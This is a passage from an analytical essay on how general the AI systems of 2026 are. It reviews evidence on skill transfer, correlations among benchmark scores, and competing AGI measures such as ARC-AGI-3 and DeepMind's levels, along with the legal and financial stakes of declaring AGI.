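| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. But training on mathematics did little for its logic, and its puzzle-solving improved much only when it trained on puzzles.

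Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics when it learned to predict text, and that practice at almost any kind of reasoning makes it use what it knows. This seems more plausible than the idea that stories about knights and knaves teach algebra. The model had probably seen far fewer puzzles of these kinds, so other training had less knowledge to bring out. If they are right, much of what researchers measure as transfer is a model getting better at using knowledge it already has. This still counts as transfer, but it depends on the model having been given the knowledge earlier. Yang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly. One way to do so would be to train one model on text that includes mathematics and another on text that does not, and then give both the same logic problems.

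Other experiments in 2026 also found that puzzles can help with mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers further training, using only puzzles in which the solver must satisfy a set of constraints. This raised its ceiling on hard mathematics problems from 16% to 36%. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compared two models trained on different sets of artificial tasks. The one with more varied training was better at working out the structure of hard mathematics problems, while the other was better at long mechanical calculations. The paper concludes that a general preference for looking at a problem's structure can carry over, but a model still needs practice in a subject to perform the steps reliably.

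### Specialists against generalists

If skills carry over well, a general system should eventually catch up with specialists in their own fields. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, gives a rough comparison. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on its problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 a version of Gemini, a general-purpose model, solved five and scored 35, which was enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

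This isn't a clean experiment, because the problems change every year, the general system benefited from another year of research, and DeepMind had given it extra training in mathematics. Still, Voss had argued that a specialised program will beat an equally powerful general one, and here the specialists led for only a year.

In materials science, a specialised model can still match the best general models. *FrontierMat* (2026) tests models on research and development problems in that field. GPT-6 Astra got 53.7% of the available marks, and a small open model with further training in materials science got 55.4%, a statistical tie. Before that training, the small model had scored 36.7%, so specialising closed a 17-point gap with GPT-6 Astra. The small model's developers also wrote the test, which may have helped it.

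Unlike AlphaGo, this specialist started as a general language model and then learned one field in more depth, the approach Loukides favoured in 2022. It is evidence that specialised training is useful on top of broad training, but it doesn't show that specialised training could replace broad training.

### Why good models are good at most things

Researchers have also looked for general ability by comparing the test scores of many finished models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history, ethics and common sense. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average for people is about 0.45 to 0.50. A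 single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, while the similar *g* factor accounts for 40 to 50% in people.

Later studies found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number, which predicts most of its scores quite well. It also cites an analysis that found a second, smaller component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on this component are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

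None of this shows that learning one skill improves another. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Similarly, a larger language model may be better at both history and algebra because it has more room for each. A developer who collects more text from the Internet will also usually get more history and more algebra, which would improve the model at both even if neither subject helped with the other.

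Differences in model size can't fully explain the correlation of 0.73 between tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network. If size were the only thing connecting two tests, the correlation between them would be the product of each test's correlation with size. Two tests that each correlated 0.54 with size would therefore have a correlation of only 0.29 with each other. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of scale, because models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text.

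Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. His statistical model, in which size contributes to several separate abilities, predicted scores on unseen tests better than a standard method did. According to Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The drop is substantial, but size leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

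Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used their release dates instead. He analysed 96 versions of recent models, counting the same model at different effort settings separately, with scores on 12 tests from July 2026. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared, and it closely tracked release date. After Zhu adjusted for date, its share fell to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Newer models are also better, so adjusting for date removes some genuine progress along with whatever else has changed.

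The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that on four tests the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after companies began releasing models that specialise in reasoning. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) takes this as evidence that scaling has made models more specialised rather than more general.

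I don't think the result supports that conclusion. The 64% figure comes from only four models. Leading models also scored close to full marks on some of the tests, and a test on which every model scores about the same can't reveal much of a pattern. More importantly, the general factor measures how closely abilities rise and fall together across models, not how many abilities a model has. If some students go from Bs in everything to As in mathematics and Bs in the rest, their marks become less uniform even though they haven't got worse at anything.

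### What the evidence implies for each view

The correlations are little help in deciding between the views. They fit Hanson's idea of shared modules as well as they fit a single general ability, and they would also appear if bigger models learned more separate skills. The training experiments are more useful because researchers changed one thing and measured what happened to the rest.

For the view that specialised systems add up to general intelligence, AlphaZero and MuZero matter more as methods of producing specialists than as specialists themselves. They show that Drexler's development service could train a new specialist without human examples, at least for games, where success is exactly defined.

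People who think general intelligence needs its own design can point to uneven transfer between tasks. Training the small Qwen model on mathematics barely improved its performance on puzzles, as they would expect if it had learned particular subjects rather than how to reason. But the same network got 98% of the logic problems right after training on logic, so its design could handle them even though mathematics training hadn't taught it to. The critics can still say that a general intelligence shouldn't need separate training for each new kind of problem, and the 2026 results support them on that.

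The results best fit the view that training on one broad task produces general ability, particularly if Yang and colleagues are right that the model had already learned its mathematics from predicting text. Their explanation also suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable problems will help least with work that people seldom write about. This gives some reason to doubt that strong results in mathematics and programming will carry over to everything else.

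Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI to specialise, argue that skills compete for a network's limited capacity. Yang and colleagues found such competition when they trained a model on mathematics after science, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. But reversing the order raised the science score to 40.8%, and training on mathematics, science and logic together gave a higher logic score than training on logic alone (95.4% against 88.1%). Limited capacity alone would not explain either gain.

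## How general the AI systems of 2026 are

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on this period, and perhaps on this model, as the arrival of AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

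OpenAI's definitions of AGI don't help much. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) cites two. The company's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere OpenAI has defined it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools and how much memory. Several proposed measures specify such details precisely enough to produce a number or a grade.

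### Adding up scores over every environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, proposed the most abstract measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Goldblum and colleagues used the same measure to study real data. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

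Suppose there are only four environments, with K equal to 3, 3, 4 and 4. A specialist that scores 1 in an environment with K = 3 and 0 in the others gets a total of 2⁻³, or 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all four gets a higher total of 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or 0.1875.

A fifth environment with K = 1 would have a weight of 0.5. If the generalist scored 0.5 there too, its total would rise to 0.4375, but a specialist that mastered only the new environment would get 0.5 and win. The formula rewards breadth, but performance in one very simple environment can outweigh performance across many others.

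The lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would score very well. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that almost any program can rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on the choice of language.

Nobody can calculate Astra's score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K for all of them. The toy case is still useful because anyone who designs a practical test must also choose which tasks to include and how much each should count.

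### How efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's formula gives full credit for skill regardless of how a machine acquired it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected that developers can produce high skill at almost any single task with enough programming or practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its starting knowledge and the amount of experience it had. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The measure also gives more credit for learning tasks that differ more from those the learner has already met.

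Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which turns this idea into tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the term AGI only for a system that can learn whatever people can learn, and just as efficiently. The test consists of original puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares, with a few controls and no instructions. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge wouldn't help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people finished.

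The score for each level is

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed, with a cap slightly above the human standard. If a person takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what earlier ones taught.

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation contrasted this with humans' ability to solve every game, although most individuals can't solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A full score therefore means matching the people who succeeded, which is much harder than matching the average person.

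### Why Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for Astra on a set of games that the public can't see, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could keep notes between moves, but it lost the hidden reasoning that had led to each move. The second harness, called a provider adapter, used OpenAI's features to keep the reasoning and condense the history when it got too long.

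OpenAI had examined this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that Sol had to work out each game afresh on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning between turns and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

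ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made hardly any difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, although there Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it reasoned more in its notes, which the harness kept, when hidden reasoning was switched off.

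Which figure to use depends on the comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize wants a common harness for this reason, and it also expects a future AGI to manage without special help.

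The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human testers weren't allowed a notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize's main argument against custom harnesses doesn't apply to the adapter either, because it only improves memory and contains no ideas about any game. Researchers had built another harness around a few of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while staying at 0% on another. Much of that success was due to the people who had studied the games.

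So The Next Web's headline is exaggerated. Astra needed the memory to do well, but memory alone would not have been enough, since Sol had the same kind of memory and got only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

### What full marks leave open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that full marks wouldn't prove this. The games have a definite way to win and fixed rules, so a move that opens a door once will open it again in the same situation. Someone who starts a business can't be sure that what worked once will work again, and may have to change the goal halfway through. Earlier systems' low scores on the test were good evidence that they couldn't learn as people do. A system that scores high avoids that objection, but its score doesn't show that it can learn everything else.

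The scoring also measures efficiency only by the number of actions, not by cost. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Practice before the test isn't counted either, although Chollet's original measure includes it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a model without much general ability could have beaten the two earlier versions of the test. Its developers could have had it generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then trained it on the solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally. Google's Gemini 3 used the older tests' code for colours in its reasoning, though nobody had given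 it the code. ARC Prize deliberately made the new version's hidden games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but outsiders still can't tell how much Astra practised on similar games.

Other companies caught up within about two months. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are probably not standard-harness scores, since the score listed for GPT-6 is the one it got with the adapter. The ability is far from universal, though. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a model called Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the first version of the test, where the player works out a rule from a few examples, but they scored 72.44% and 2.55% respectively on the third. The first version alone would not have shown how much they differ in handling new problems.

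Astra's results on other tests are uneven too. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works by typing commands. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because whoever writes a test decides how hard to make it, so a comparison with the previous model, Sol, is more informative. According to The Next Web, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its overall index, despite Astra's huge gain on ARC-AGI-3. Astra invented fewer facts and did better at long pieces of office work, but it got worse at bank customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

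### A grid of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. It grades narrow and general systems separately, comparing their performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
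| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The grid classifies Deep Blue better than the seven-type scheme does, because it allows a system to be both narrow and very good. It also explains some disagreements about when AGI arrives. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that AGI had arrived in 2023, they could have meant the first row of the general column. Most people who say it still hasn't arrived have a row further down in mind.

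To reach a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Suppose testers give Astra 100 tasks. It beats everyone at 20, reaches the top 10% at another 15 and the median at another 25, and falls below the median at the other 40. If "most" means more than half, Astra is a competent AGI, because it reaches the median at 60 tasks. It isn't an expert AGI, even if it is better than every mathematician in the world, because it reaches the top 10% at only 35.

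These figures are invented, and a different list of tasks could change the result. If the testers added 30 tasks and Astra fell short of the median on all of them, it would reach the median on only 60 of 130, and its rating would drop to "emerging". DeepMind's grid clarifies what people disagree about, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

### Ten abilities, equally weighted

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory in psychology, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper adapts tests for ten broad abilities and gives each ability a maximum of ten points.

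| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The standard is an educated adult, so a system gets no credit for exceeding it. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics with skills up to calculus, so Astra's results on research mathematics can't raise that score. Astra could beat GPT-5's total only by gaining some of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed, most of which are for memory, perception and speed. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra. The two ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that memory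 is still a weakness. OpenAI's adapter preserved Astra's reasoning during a game, but the long-term memory tests check what a system remembers later, such as a preference that a user mentioned once.

Adding up the points lets high scores on some abilities make up for a zero on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being at least adequate at everything, since a person with an extreme weakness in one of these abilities usually has serious trouble functioning. It therefore considers other ways of averaging, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean is zero. A system that scored 57% on every ability would get 57% by either method.

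Neither average is obviously right. Multiplying makes sense if the abilities depend on each other. A lawyer who can't remember yesterday's meeting, for example, can't apply her reasoning to the case. But multiplying is too harsh if something else can make up for the weakness. An agent can partly make up for missing long-term memory by keeping notes, although Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test the underlying abilities so that such workarounds don't hide what is missing.

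The score also depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this kind of criticism. It accepts that the psychological theory provides a fairly stable list of abilities, because people who make claims about AI can't rewrite it. But researchers still decide how to adapt the human tests, what memory to allow and how to combine the results. The theory also leaves out the ability to act independently, so an AI that does nothing until somebody prompts it could in principle score 100%.

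### Who does the adapting

Another approach classifies systems by how much people have to do for them rather than by how many abilities they have. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) starts from hyperparameters, the settings that people choose instead of leaving the system to work them out. Developers of a typical neural network choose its type and size, how fast it learns, when training stops and dozens of other things. Kriuk calls a system narrow if it has many such settings, automated if it tunes them with a program that has settings of its own, and adaptive if it has none. A general system would also form its own goals.

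Kriuk thinks language models are much less adaptive than they look, because people still set them up, though at a different stage, by choosing the wording of a prompt or the data for further training. He adds that a language model can't change its own structure. It can't become a decision tree, which is a series of simple yes-or-no questions, even if that would solve the problem better.

The objection about structure is weaker for agents, which can write the program that a problem needs. In another harness, which allowed it to run code, Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a route finder, then added a program for combat and another for predicting the patrols. These programs adapted the overall system to the game without changing the network.

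Prompts are harder to classify, because Kriuk's definition doesn't clearly separate trying ten wordings until one works, which is tuning, from telling a colleague what you want, which isn't. The distinction hardly matters on ARC-AGI-3, since in the official prompt every model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win, and nobody had to change the prompt between games.

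An AI system is narrow if people have to rework it when the task changes, and by that test Astra was not narrow across those games. However, people had done a huge amount of work beforehand, and their choice of harness made a difference of 37 points. Kriuk is right that building these models takes more people than ever, but generality depends more on how much work people have to do for each new task.

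### The Marcus and Brundage tasks

At the end of 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Those odds only make sense for Brundage if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

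Seven of the tasks are ones many educated people can do, or could do with the right training: follow a new film, explain the characters in a new novel, write accurate short biographies, write legal briefs without invented cases, learn almost any new video game in a few hours, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

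When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his comment. A panel of judges will decide whether a system has succeeded, but his assessment looks too harsh on proofs. After a more capable OpenAI model had proved the Navier–Stokes result, Astra translated the proof into a checkable form. The task requires a system to do this for arbitrary published proofs, so one example doesn't settle whether Astra would succeed, but Astra clearly has the ability. Its success at unfamiliar puzzle games is weaker evidence for the video game task, which covers "almost any" game, including fast ones in three dimensions.

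Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this, since ordinary educated people could do only seven of the tasks, and an AI that does eight must therefore produce at least one prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery. Marcus is also one of the researchers behind the ten-ability definition, which sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult, and that adult would almost certainly fail the bet. Failing it therefore wouldn't show that a system is less general than a person, although passing it would be very strong evidence of wide ability.

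### Why experts still disagree

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four San Diego researchers wrote in a *Nature* comment that human-level intelligence was already here. They argued that general intelligence takes enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, expertise in every field or a human way of thinking. No person is expert in every field, so requiring it would mean that people aren't generally intelligent either.

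This is a good argument against very demanding definitions, but it doesn't show that the models of the time were broad enough. A month later, leading models scored below 1% on games that members of the public could solve. Poor memory explains part of that failure, but Sol, a later and better model, still scored less than 40% with its memory restored, so there was a real gap in the models' abilities.

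Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is sure that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, especially if physical tasks count. But most professors also can't do some trivial things that a child can, such as setting up a new games console. A few odd failures don't make a mind narrow, but failures do matter if there are many of them, or if they share a cause that would affect most jobs, such as being unable to remember what happened last week.

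Johnson's objection is more basic. She says there is no stable definition of AGI to judge Astra against, and that a high score shows strong performance on a test but can't by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. She is right, but the same objection applies equally to the claim that Astra definitely isn't AGI. DeepMind's levels partly avoid the problem because they have several thresholds instead of one.

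In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe ChatGPT as excelling at reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but write that most experts still class it as narrow AI, as IBM does.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows an idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When scientists give a vague everyday word an exact definition, the definition can be more or less useful, but not simply true or false. Zoologists, for example, narrowed the meaning of "fish" to exclude whales because this let them say more that was true of all fish. Someone choosing software for a hospital could likewise use the ten abilities to look for weak points. A researcher studying learning would do better with Chollet's measure, and neither person would have to decide which is the real definition of AGI.

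Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial reason to announce AGI, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. According to TechSpot, this was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. Marcus, on the other side, has a bet and his reputation at stake. These interests don't show who is right, but they are good reasons to look at the test results rather than the announcements.

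### Where the label has legal and financial effects

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although a great deal of his company's money depended on it for years.

Under OpenAI's earlier agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that it had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI came first.

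OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. The payments therefore did not depend on whether Brockman was right when he spoke of AGI in September.

European law uses a much lower threshold. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so it would qualify, although hardly anyone calls it AGI.

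The Commission in effect uses computing power as a first filter and then looks at what the model can do. Its guidelines give examples of models whose training exceeded the threshold but which it still treats as narrow. A model that only plays chess or video games fails the rule of thumb because it doesn't generate language or images. A model that only transcribes speech passes because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because its range of tasks is too small.

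Under this classification, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model could pose risks to society as a whole, and the developer must also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on whether the company calls its model AGI, and making that claim doesn't mean anyone has to approve the model before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that Europe has no check before release and that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary.
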